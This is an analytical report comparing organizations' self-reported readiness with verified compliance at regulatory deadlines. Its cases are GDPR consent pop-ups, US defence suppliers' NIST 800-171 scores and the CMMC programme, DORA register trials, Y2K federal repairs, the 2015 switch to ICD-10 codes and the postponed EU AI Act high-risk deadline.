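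Consent pop-ups on websites are one of the few parts of GDPR compliance that outsiders can inspect without a company's cooperation. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. They checked whether visitors had to agree explicitly, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions.

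So at most 11.8% of these sites fully complied. Dividing that share by Ponemon's forecast of 52% gives a ratio of at most 0.23. The comparison is rough, because the sites were not a sample of the companies in any survey. But redesigning a pop-up is far easier than finding every copy of a customer's data, and most of these sites had not done it nearly two years after the deadline.

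## Self-ratings put to the test: US defence suppliers and European financial firms

In health care and data protection, auditors mostly checked different organizations from those that reported compliance. The reporting error, the gap between self-reported and verified readiness, can be examined more closely among US defence suppliers, because each supplier scores itself on a fixed scale and an outside assessor can later score the same company on that scale.

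Suppliers also risk more by giving a false answer than a hospital does in an e-mail survey, so their self-ratings ought to be more careful than most. A company that knowingly misrepresents its security to the government may have to pay three times the government's losses, plus up to $27,018 for each false claim, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

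### A deadline without inspectors

The rule covers information that is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data with a military use. Suppliers that keep it on their own networks must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard has 110 requirements in 14 categories, including system access, staff training, and physical security.

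Suppliers had to comply by December 31, 2017. The Defense Department's assessment centre for suppliers began pilot assessments in June 2019, 18 months after the deadline, according to its timeline (DIBCAC, 2020). Until then, the department relied largely on what suppliers told it.

The suppliers' attestations were partly forecasts. A company bidding for a contract had to attest that it complied "or will comply" with the standard. The inspector general's 2023 report also describes the duty as implementing the 110 requirements or developing a plan to implement them. A supplier could therefore sign in good faith with most of the work still to do, and its attestation would look the same as one from a supplier that had finished.

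Many suppliers had not read the requirements they were agreeing to. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cites an industry association survey in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the contract clause, and about 45% had not read the standard.

### What the inspector general found

For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 for reasons unrelated to security, such as an expired contract or a network that the government supplied, and found deficiencies at all nine of the others.

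| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Accounts did not lock soon enough after inactivity or failed log-ins | 8 |
| Multifactor authentication not enforced | 7 |
| Strong passwords not enforced | 7 |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 |
| Data on removable media not protected | 6 |
| System activity not properly recorded and reviewed | 3 |
| Staff had more access than their duties required | 3 |

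Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a token, on top of a password. The count of seven may be too low, because the audit's detailed text describes gaps at all nine companies. Two did not use multifactor authentication on their networks at all, and seven did not use it on every workstation.

Some of the other counts may be too high. The inspector general wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and accounts that locked after 15 minutes, but the department's chief information office objected that it was not allowed to require these of contractors. Nobody disputed that the standard required multifactor authentication.

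A system administrator at one of the companies said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, believed it was not standard for them, and promised to have it by June 2019. Another company thought it unnecessary because the building was secure. Neither reason suggests an attempt to deceive. These companies had decided for themselves which parts of the standard mattered, and a questionnaire that asked only whether they complied would probably not have shown this.

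The sample of nine companies was small, and the auditors did not choose it at random. If they had, nine failures out of nine would still be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 28% of suppliers fully complied, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if 28% did.

A later audit of ten universities and companies doing military research had somewhat better results. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that four of the ten did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities. The earlier audit covered different kinds of organization, so the improvement may not be real. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned in its report on the later audit that a new assessment rule did not apply to existing contracts, so similar problems could go undetected under those contracts.

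Between 2018 and 2023, the US Department of Defense's inspector general published five audits covering 29 contractors. All five found that the department's contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements the auditors examined. The 2019 audit also found that contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

### How the score works

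The audits list weaknesses, but they can't show how far a supplier's own rating was from the truth. Measuring that gap requires numerical scores from both the supplier and the auditor. A November 2020 contract clause, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2021), defines a "Basic Assessment" in which suppliers review their own security plans and score themselves.

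A supplier starts with 110 points, one for each requirement. It subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it does not meet, depending on the requirement's importance, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A supplier that misses two five-point requirements and three one-point requirements scores 110 − 13, or 97. The possible deductions total 313 points, so a supplier that meets none scores −203.

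The scale extends far below zero, so a supplier that scores zero has lost only about 35% of the available points. A supplier that meets half of the requirements scores about −47 if the ones it misses are of average weight.

The clause assigns every self-assessment a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives more weight to assessments by department staff. The department still collected the self-assessment scores and let suppliers win contracts based on them.

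### MORSECORP: 104 or −142

The best-documented comparison of a self-score with an outside score involves MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the US Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. Both figures come from *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a Department of Justice press release on the company's 2025 settlement.

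A supplier that scores 104 has lost six points, so it can be missing at most six of the 110 requirements. The consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented only about 22%, or roughly 24, of them, according to a 2025 note by the law firm Skadden, *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*. That is at least 80 fewer than the company had claimed.

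The two outside figures are consistent. A company missing 78% of the requirements would lose about 244 points if those requirements were of average weight, for a score of about −134. The consultant's figure of −142 is close to that, so a few heavily weighted items do not explain the negative score.

It is hard to believe that MORSECORP's security worsened by 246 points in the 18 months between the two scores, though some decline is possible. The company also admitted that it had not fully implemented the standard at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it submitted its score, although a self-assessment is supposed to be a review of such plans.

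Skadden writes that MORSECORP knew the score of 104 was wrong when it submitted it. The company told SecurityWeek that it had not committed fraud, that it settled to avoid the cost of litigation, and that an outside assessor had since validated a score of 110. Whatever the company believed in 2021, it must have known about the problem after July 2022, but it left the 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

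An organization that learns its self-rating was wrong doesn't necessarily correct it, so any survey of self-reported readiness can include ratings that someone inside the organization has long known to be wrong.

### Whether assessors found only the worst

MORSECORP is a poor guide to the typical supplier, because insiders have little reason to sue a company whose score is right. The case began with a lawsuit by the company's head of security, according to another law firm's note, Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

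Selection of this kind can make gross overstatement look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20% of suppliers grossly overstate their scores, and that an insider is 16 times as likely to complain about one of these as about any other supplier. Then 80% of the companies under investigation will have grossly overstated their scores, four times the share in the industry. By October 2023 the inspector general had helped with five fraud investigations and found late or missing fixes for vulnerabilities in all five, but those cases are almost no guide to suppliers in general.

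The 2019 audit is less open to this objection. The Secretary of Defense requested it for the whole department, and the published method doesn't mention any suspicion of particular companies. Even so, an auditor who chooses a sample by judgment may favour companies with many contracts or especially sensitive data, and the nine companies chosen had 3,374 contracts between them.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Reality Check* reports on assessments of contractors that knew about the rule and were motivated to meet it. None fully complied, and on average they had implemented 39% of the controls. If the missing controls were of average weight, that would be a score of about −80. Companies that ask for an assessment may do so because they know they are behind, and assessors benefit from bad results. But a supplier that had never read the standard is unlikely to have done better.

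The most useful evidence comes from companies that chose to be tested. MeriTalk reports that in CyberSheath's 2026 survey of 302 contractors, 63% of those that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Almost all (97%) had used a managed services provider or an advisory firm to prepare. These companies presumably thought they were ready for the assessment, but more than a third were not.

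The 63% probably overstates the industry's performance, because companies that book an early assessment tend to be the best prepared, and a company that failed may be reluctant to admit it in a survey. But it could be too low as a measure of security, since a supplier can fail over a few missing documents and still be reasonably secure.

### Certification and the surveys that preceded it

The Defense Department responded to unreliable self-ratings with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It set up the programme in 2020 and simplified it in 2024, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The programme has three levels. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year. Those with more sensitive information need a self-assessment or an outside assessment every three years, and the department itself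 assesses the most critical ones.

The requirements began appearing in contracts in November 2025 and were to spread over about 36 months, according to Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*. In the first phase, suppliers continued to score themselves. A second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have brought in outside assessors.

Most of the surveys that tracked suppliers' preparations came from firms with something to sell. One of these firms, CyberSheath, is a consultancy that helps contractors comply. In its October 2025 report, 69% of contractors claimed compliance through self-assessment but only 1% were fully prepared for the new programme, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The two figures measure different things, since certification requires evidence as well as controls, but both come from the contractors.

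The 69% is hard to reconcile with the scores in the same series of surveys. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* gives an average self-score of +33 for 2025. If 69% of contractors had earned 110, the rest would have needed an average of about −138 to bring the mean down to +33, almost as low as MORSECORP's score. More likely, many of those claiming compliance had scores well below 110 and a plan to close the gaps, as the rules had long allowed. Asking for a score in a survey is therefore more informative than asking for a yes or no, even when nobody checks the score.

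In 2026 the average score rose to +51. But MeriTalk reports that the share of contractors confident in their scores' accuracy fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Upcoming outside assessments are a plausible cause, because a company preparing for one has to collect proof for each requirement and discovers what it can't prove. The samples may also have changed from year to year. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the median contractor in the 2026 survey thought it was 70% ready for a certification review.

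Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* reports higher confidence than CyberSheath, with 96% of contractors confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since CyberSheath's 65% counts only those who were "extremely" or "very" confident. In Kiteworks' survey, 29% of contractors passed a test of evidence that included having a current score on file, so at most 30% of the confident contractors can have passed. Kiteworks designed the test and sells software for producing such evidence, so the size of the gap between confidence and evidence deserves some suspicion, although its direction agrees with everything the auditors found.

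### The suspended test

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, suspended outside assessments of suppliers, four months before they were due to begin on a large scale. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. Suppliers still have to meet the standard and score themselves, and the government will assess some of them directly.

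Because of the suspension, nobody will find out how many suppliers would have been ready by November 2026. The industry's difficulties helped bring about the reprieve, as happened with HIPAA's transactions rule in 2003.

The department then began a review. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the department will use a list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark in the meantime. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. Companies that found the programme expensive had the most reason to respond. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*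 (2026).

The strongest defence of outside assessment came from The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms. It told the department that self-assessment had "proven to be a failed methodology", even with the threat of the False Claims Act. It also reported that about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025, a little over 100 a month. The Cyber AB had to meet the same standard, and it wrote that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a mock assessment and then DIBCAC's official one supplied. That admission is more valuable than its opinion of self-assessment, because it depends on the programme for its existence.

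The explanation it gave applies to almost any organization. The people who fill in a self-assessment are usually the IT and security staff, and their managers can see every gap they report as a failure of their work. If so, a chief executive may sign an inflated score without knowing it, and threatening the company with penalties won't help much unless the staff feel safe reporting bad news.

Outside assessments have weaknesses too. In a 2025 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had no quality assurance process to verify that The Cyber AB authorized only qualified assessment firms. The department's chief information officer also objects that the programme focuses too much on a single point in time. The Cyber AB's own experience partly supports this objection, because after passing it had to keep reviewing logs, updating its plans and controlling changes to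 its systems to remain compliant. An organization's readiness can decline during the three years its certificate is valid, though a self-score can also become outdated.

### A rehearsal for European financial firms

The Cyber AB learned of its gaps from the mock assessment while it still had time to fix them. European financial supervisors offered firms a similar chance before the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect on January 17, 2025. This EU law covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology risks and requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers.

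In the summer of 2024, the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets held a trial run in which 1,039 firms submitted draft registers. In December the authorities reported that only 6.5% of the registers they analysed had passed all 116 data checks, and that half of the rest had failed fewer than five.

About 47% of the registers failed one to four checks, and another 47% failed five or more. The pass rate was low partly because a register had to pass all 116 checks. If it had a 97.7% chance of passing each one, and the chances were independent, it would pass them all only 6.5% of the time. But on that assumption only about 14% of registers would have failed five or more checks, so a large group of firms must have been much further behind than the rest.

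Participation was voluntary, which probably attracted firms that had already started work. But they submitted drafts months before the law applied, when failing a check did not breach it. The 6.5% therefore does not measure or predict the rate of compliance.

Firms had to produce their registers for the trial run, whereas a questionnaire only collects their opinions about them. A manager answering a questionnaire might sincerely expect the register to be ready without knowing that half the contracts lack an identification code. Firms also learned from the trial run which checks they had failed, so they could correct the faults before the official submissions in 2025. However, automated checks of this sort find blank or inconsistent entries but can't detect a supplier that the firm forgot to list.

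## Two deadlines that went better than feared: the year 2000 and new medical codes

Most of the organizations described so far were less ready than they had forecast, but two American deadlines went better than expected. In December 1997, a congressional overseer projected that some federal agencies would need until 2019 to repair their computers for the year 2000. Two years later, agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready. Two months before US health care switched to new medical codes in October 2015, fewer than half of the physician practices in an industry survey said they would be ready. After the switch, Medicare rejected no more claims than usual.

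### The date fault and its repair

The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight explains in *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) that programmers in the 1960s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1966 became 66. In 1998, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1966 by subtracting 66 from 98. In 2000, the same calculation would give −66. Programs that handled future dates failed before 2000. One Defense Department computer read the end of a three-year contract as January 1, 1900, and issued a notice that the contract was 97 years overdue.

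Agencies worked through five phases: learning about the problem, listing their systems and deciding which were "mission-critical" (essential to an important government function), repairing the programs, testing them, and putting them back into service. A repair could expand every year to four digits or use a shortcut called windowing, in which the computer reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. A system that needed repair counted as compliant only once it had passed its tests and was running again.

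In early 1997, 12 of the 14 federal departments planned to put their repaired systems into service in the last three months of 1999. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that supervised the work, thought this left too little time for testing. In its third quarterly report, OMB moved the government-wide deadline from November 1999 to March 1999. An agency that missed the new deadline would still have nine months before its computers could fail.

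### Projections from past pace

Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the issue, graded the agencies using their own quarterly reports. His staff also projected when each would finish at its current pace. In December 1997, the projected dates were 2019 for the Energy and Labor departments, 2012 for Defense, 2010 for Transportation and 2004 for the Treasury.

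The administration was much more confident. A senior OMB official told Congress in July 1997 that the problem would be "a non-event". John Koskinen, the president's adviser on the year 2000, forecast that all critical systems would be ready (Route Fifty, *All critical government systems will be ready, Koskinen says*, 1999).

Horn also made projections for the whole government. The June figure below comes from Government Executive (1998), a magazine for federal managers that also published the November figure.

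| Projection made | Share of mission-critical systems expected to be ready | Share reported ready |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | 63% by January 2000 | 99.9% (December 1999) |
| June 1998 | 62% by March 1999 | 92% |
| October 1998 | 66% by March 1999 | 92% |
| November 1998 | just over two-thirds by March 1999 | 92% |

The share of compliant systems rose from 21% in May 1997 to 50% in August 1998, about 6 percentage points a quarter. It then rose nearly three times as fast, reaching 92% by the March 1999 deadline, according to GAO. OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) counts 6,167 of 6,175 systems compliant that December.

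Some projections for individual agencies were even further off. *Meeting the Deadline, Mostly* (Barr, 1999) reported that in August 1998 Horn had calculated a finishing date of 2030 for the Education Department. By March 1999 the department had repaired all 14 of its critical systems, and an independent contractor had checked them. Horn was too optimistic about the Agency for International Development. In June 1998 he expected 17% of its systems to be ready by the deadline, but none of its seven critical systems was.

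### Why past pace was a poor guide

Horn's method counted finished systems and ignored partly finished ones. Suppose an agency starts repairing 100 systems at once and each takes a year. After nine months it has finished none, so Horn's method would project that it never will, even though it will finish all of them three months later.

The federal figures partly fit this pattern. In August 1998, only half of all mission-critical systems were compliant. But of the systems that needed repair, agencies had already rewritten 71% and returned 37% to service, according to OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998). About a third of the systems needing repair were rewritten but not yet finished, and Horn's projection did not count this partial progress. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* shows that between November 1998 and February 1999, the share of the systems needing repair that had passed testing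 rose from 60% to 87%, and the share back in service rose from 52% to 76%.

The projections were also unstable because they relied on one or two quarters of progress. In early 1998, Horn estimated that the Department of Veterans Affairs would have all its systems ready by March 1999. Three months later, he lowered the estimate to 64%. A single system made up 7% of the Education Department's total, so one late repair could move its projected date by years.

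Agencies also sped up, partly because the projections alarmed people. From June 1998, OMB made the agencies it was worried about report every month. The vice president met the heads of the slowest ones, and the defense secretary warned that owners of late systems might lose their technology funding. Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the Energy Department later said Horn's report cards had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them. Horn meant the grades to have this effect, so the projections were partly warnings, and agencies made them less accurate by acting on them.

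Better tools also helped. OMB told GAO that software that could find and fix date faults automatically had removed the worry about a shortage of programmers.

A forecaster still shouldn't trust a plan over a record. In August 1998, OMB was troubled that many agencies planned to finish a large number of systems in the last month before the deadline. The big banks had made similar plans, and nearly all of them were late. The agencies differed from the banks because anyone could see how much work was already in progress. The banks' ratings didn't show this, and projecting from the banks' slow pace would have given a fairly accurate forecast.

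Horn's other argument was closer to an outside view. The government seldom installs a new computer system on schedule, and a witness had told the subcommittee that about 80% of computer projects costing over $5 million fail. But new computer projects were probably the wrong reference class, because many agencies were repairing systems that already worked, which is easier than building new ones. Horn recognized the difference and singled out agencies that planned to replace their systems as taking a high risk.

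Progress slowed again near the end. In the quarter to August 1999, compliance improved by only one percent, and the Defense Department was at 89%, according to Government Executive's *Horn* (1999). Anyone extrapolating from the rapid progress of early 1999 would have predicted that every system would be ready by May.

### How far to trust the count

At first, agencies' reports of their own readiness were no more reliable than those of hospitals or defence suppliers. The Defense Department had reported 430 systems as compliant by November 1997. Its inspector general checked a random sample and estimated that only 109 of the 430, or 25%, had been adequately validated. The others may have worked, but the department had no good evidence that they did. In May 1998, the Agriculture Department reported 15 replacement systems as compliant while they were still being planned.

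These errors came to light more than a year before the deadline. By August 1998, every large agency had a programme of independent verification, in which someone other than the system's manager checked the work. OMB reported that these checks had revealed some systems wrongly thought to be compliant, and that agencies still had time to fix them.

Agencies also kept shrinking the list of mission-critical systems, which made progress look faster. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) reports that agencies cut the list by 647 systems in one quarter, to 6,696. That quarter, the compliant share rose from 50% to 61%. If all the dropped systems were unfinished, the share would have reached only about 56% on the old list, so dropping them could account for up to half of the rise.

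But relabelling can't explain the final result. Horn had counted almost 8,000 mission-critical systems in March 1998. The 6,167 that were compliant in December 1999 are about 77% of that number, still well above the projected 63%. Agencies had also finished work on over 97% of their less critical systems by then, so they had probably repaired or retired most of the systems they removed from the mission-critical list.

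The government counted systems, while the surveys in banking and health care counted organizations, which is a bigger problem for comparison. Counted by organization, 13 of the 24 large agencies (54%) had finished all their critical systems by the March 1999 deadline, not much better than the health care providers' record on security. By December, 22 of the 24 (92%) had finished. The agencies' success therefore owes a lot to the nine months between the official deadline and the start of 2000.

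Horn's standard was stricter than OMB's because it also covered areas such as contingency plans and data exchanges with outsiders. In November 1999, he gave the government a B+ and judged that 12 agencies had finished preparing, while eight more had fixed their computers but not tested them enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says*.

The agencies badly underestimated the cost. OMB's estimate rose from $2.3 billion in early 1997 to $8.38 billion in December 1999, more than three and a half times as much. The agencies were as optimistic as other planners, but because nobody could move the deadline, their error led to higher spending instead of delay.

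Banks were even less able to overstate their readiness, because federal regulators examined every insured bank's preparations. By autumn 1999, the regulators rated more than 99% of the banks satisfactory. No one examined small firms this way. The White House council on the year 2000 had warned that many of them planned to wait and repair whatever broke, and OMB's December report still listed small business among the areas with work to do.

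### What failed in January 2000

The most serious federal failure was at a Defense Department intelligence ground station, which could not process data from its satellites and did not return to full operation until January 3. In December, the department had listed only six critical systems as unfinished, mainly administrative ones. It had therefore either counted the ground station as ready or left it off the critical list.

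Other failures were smaller. The air traffic control system that warns of dangerous winds near the ground stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. A weather display sent data marked 2010, and Oregon paid some welfare clients a day late. On February 29, Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility did not recognize the date and was down for about ten hours.

By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had also received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Most came from health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, which presumably delayed payment, but GAO does not report any harm to patients.

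There were certainly more failures than these. Willemssen (2000) told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that the government's reporting system concentrated on faults that disrupted services and that private companies did not have to report anything. Organizations also used the holiday weekend to find and fix errors before they mattered.

### Good preparation or an exaggerated threat

January 2000 would have been quiet if the repairs had been thorough or if the threat had never been serious. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations helped create, credited the repairs and said that without them the fault would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world.

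Tests before 2000 support this view for some systems. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its assembly plants in 1997, the security system failed and people could not leave the building. A similar test on a North Sea oil rig stopped the equipment that detects a deadly gas. In 1995, an insurance company's computer deleted 700 records because it read expiry dates in 2000 as dates in 1900. The Medicare claims also support this view, because providers that did not upgrade produced wrong dates.

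The evidence for exaggeration is strongest on embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps. The House committee reported an estimate that 2–5% of the world's microchips had the date problem. But in a statement printed in the same report, Horn said that at most 50 million of about 25 billion chips, or 0.2%, depended on date calculations. An engineer testified in September 1998 that fewer than 10% of the world's enterprises had begun serious testing of embedded systems, and that even the United States had too few trained people to test them all. If so, many chips must have gone into 2000 untested. They caused no widespread breakdown, so most were evidently harmless.

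Many other countries had started later and done less, so they provide a rough comparison. In early 1999, a US Senate committee expected the most serious effects abroad and was particularly worried about Russia's nuclear power and missile systems, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Russia had no nuclear or missile disaster, and few countries reported serious disruption.

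That suggests some of the American spending may have been unnecessary, but there are other explanations. The United States had nearly half of the world's computer capacity, so it had more to repair. Late starters could also copy solutions that others had already paid for, an advantage the Senate committee's final report stressed, according to GAO. And some failures overseas went unreported because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

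The danger was probably real for large systems that store and compare dates, such as those that pay benefits, and overstated for most other equipment. A system that was never at risk would have worked in January whether or not anyone had repaired it. For judging the agencies' forecasts, the quiet start to 2000 is therefore weaker evidence of readiness than the earlier tests and independent checks.

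### New medical codes in 2015

The International Classification of Diseases gives every diagnosis a code, which American doctors and hospitals put on their claims for payment. The US version of the ninth edition, ICD-9, had about 14,000 diagnosis codes. The tenth, ICD-10, has nearly 70,000, because it records details such as which arm is broken. Every provider had to train staff and change its software, and insurers had to be able to read the new codes on the same day.

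The government set the deadline for October 1, 2013, then moved it to 2014. In the spring of 2014, Congress ruled out any date before October 1, 2015. The extra time must have helped some organizations, but each delay also gave others a reason to wait for another.

The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry group that advises the government, surveyed the industry repeatedly. In its August 2015 survey, nearly nine in ten hospitals said they would be ready on October 1. Fewer than half of physician practices said the same, and many of the rest were unsure. Only about a fifth of practices had started or finished testing with outside partners.

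CMS, which runs Medicare, published results for October 1 to 27:

| Medicare claims | Usual or expected rate | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected as incomplete or invalid | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-10 code | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-9 code | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| Denied | 10% | 10.1% |

A rejected claim never enters the payment system, whereas a denied claim does, but Medicare refuses to pay it. CMS based the expected rates for invalid codes on its earlier tests.

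These figures count claims, while the survey counted practices, so dividing one by the other would not give a realization ratio. A few large organizations send a large share of all claims, so the overall rejection rate could hide problems at small practices. Still, if practices that normally send 1% of all claims had seen every one rejected, the overall rate would have risen from 2% to about 3%. The rate stayed at 2%, so practices with every claim rejected must have sent far less than 1% of the claims. This reasoning does not cover practices that could not send any claims, because they would not appear among the rejections.

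Software suppliers probably explain much of the gap between the survey and the outcome. A small practice relies on its supplier to update its billing program, so in August it may not have known whether it would be ready. Once the update arrived, it could have become ready within days. Suppliers that delivered on time in 2015 could have made many providers ready at once, just as late suppliers had delayed many at once under HIPAA's transactions rule. Counting every "don't know" as a failure would have made the forecast far too pessimistic.

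CMS also helped by running three rounds of end-to-end tests between January and July 2015. Volunteers sent in claims with the new codes to see whether Medicare would process them. Medicare accepted 81% of the claims in the first round, 88% in the second and 87% in the third, and many of the failures had nothing to do with the new codes. The volunteers were probably better prepared than average, but the tests also exposed faults in Medicare's own systems, and fixing those helped everyone.

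In July 2015, CMS agreed with the American Medical Association that for a year its reviewers would not deny doctors' claims merely because a code was too general, provided that it came from the right family of codes. This grace period may have prevented some denials, but it can't account for the low number of invalid codes, because claims still needed a valid ICD-10 code. The October figures therefore show whether practices could get paid, but not whether they chose the most accurate codes.

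### What the late cases lacked

Both the agencies and the medical practices could test whether they were ready before the deadline. An agency could set a computer's clock forward, and a practice could send a test claim. The result did not depend on how the manager felt about the project. A hospital preparing for HIPAA's security rule had no equivalent, because no computer test can show whether a risk analysis is thorough. Banks could have run surprise tests on themselves, but some found their gaps only in a real crisis.

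Failure would also have quickly hurt the organization itself. A practice that used the old codes for an October visit would not be paid, and a benefits agency with a broken computer would face angry claimants within days. By contrast, the banks and hospitals that missed their deadlines mostly carried on as before. The threat of lost payments has to be real to have an effect, though, and under HIPAA's transactions rule it was not.

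Dedicated money probably mattered for the federal agencies, but physician practices had no comparable fund and still managed the change. Outside checking is not enough by itself, since supervisors examined the largest banks for years without getting most of them to comply. It seems to work best when the checker can point to a specific fault that the organization can fix before the deadline. Medicare's computers did this for every test claim, and the year 2000 auditors did it for each system.

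The work was also easier to divide. An agency could finish most of its systems one at a time, reducing the danger with each one, and then test the connections between them. A bank that had repaired half of its systems, by contrast, still could not add up its risks.

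## AI rules and pledges that came with a date

Most rules on AI require organizations to list their systems, check them and keep records that someone else can inspect, which is roughly what governing AI agents requires. That should make these rules a closer reference class for agents than patient data or date repairs, but they are also harder to score. The European Union postponed its most demanding AI deadline six days before it arrived, and New York City let employers decide whether its law on hiring software covered them.

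### Europe's deadline for high-risk AI

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most other duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, including the heaviest, which cover "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. A company that builds such a system has to manage its risks, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it.

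Before the first of these dates, many companies felt better prepared than their work justified. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) found that 35.7% of respondents felt well prepared to implement the law, but only 26.2% had begun to address it. The respondents were 500 managers in Germany who worked with AI, according to Tech Monitor. More than a quarter of those who felt well prepared had not begun, even if everyone who had begun felt well prepared. Those managers may have meant that they had the staff and skills to do the work.

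Bitkom, a German industry association, found a similar share of companies working on compliance. Silicon's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act* reports that 24% of the 602 companies Bitkom surveyed had taken steps to comply. Most of these were just beginning, and only 3% of all the companies had studied the law in depth. Another 24% had never heard of it.

By 2026 the surveys no longer agreed with each other.

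| Published | Companies | Share that had acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500 managers in Germany who worked with AI | 26% had begun to address the law |
| 2024 | 602 German companies | 24% had taken steps |
| February 2026 | Medium and large companies in Poland | over 70% were taking action |
| April 2026 | Clients of one advisory firm | 22% had taken "meaningful steps" |
| Before August 2026 | Companies in a survey by CRIF, EY and Business Circle | 36% had done more than "little or no" work |

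The Polish figure comes from Poland Insight's *EY* (2026), which reports a rise of 13 percentage points in a year. A company could count as "taking action" after holding a few meetings. The 22% comes from a press release by Vision Compliance (2026), which judged its clients' preparations itself instead of asking them. The firm also sells help with the law, and companies that hire an adviser may be further behind than most. The real share in Europe could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

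Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* gives the third of the 2026 results and adds that 73% of the companies saw a high or very high need to change their existing AI systems. Since 64% had done little or nothing, at least 37% must have seen that need and still done little or nothing about it.

All these figures describe what companies had done or how they felt, not what share expected to comply by a stated date, so they cannot be used to calculate a realization ratio. The surveys before the GDPR deadline were inconsistent, but several of them measured that share.

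### How the deadline moved

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on June 29, as ComplexDiscovery reported. The amendment took effect on July 27. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, 16 months longer than before. Those built into products such as machinery have until August 2, 2028, a year longer.

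Unfinished standards were part of the reason. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into procedures companies can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Danish Standards helps write standards, so it has an interest in presenting them as important. But the argument is sound, because a company can't forecast its compliance very well until those procedures are finished.

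Governments were apparently behind as well. Each member state had to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The amendment moved the deadline for doing so to August 2027, according to the law firm VdA.

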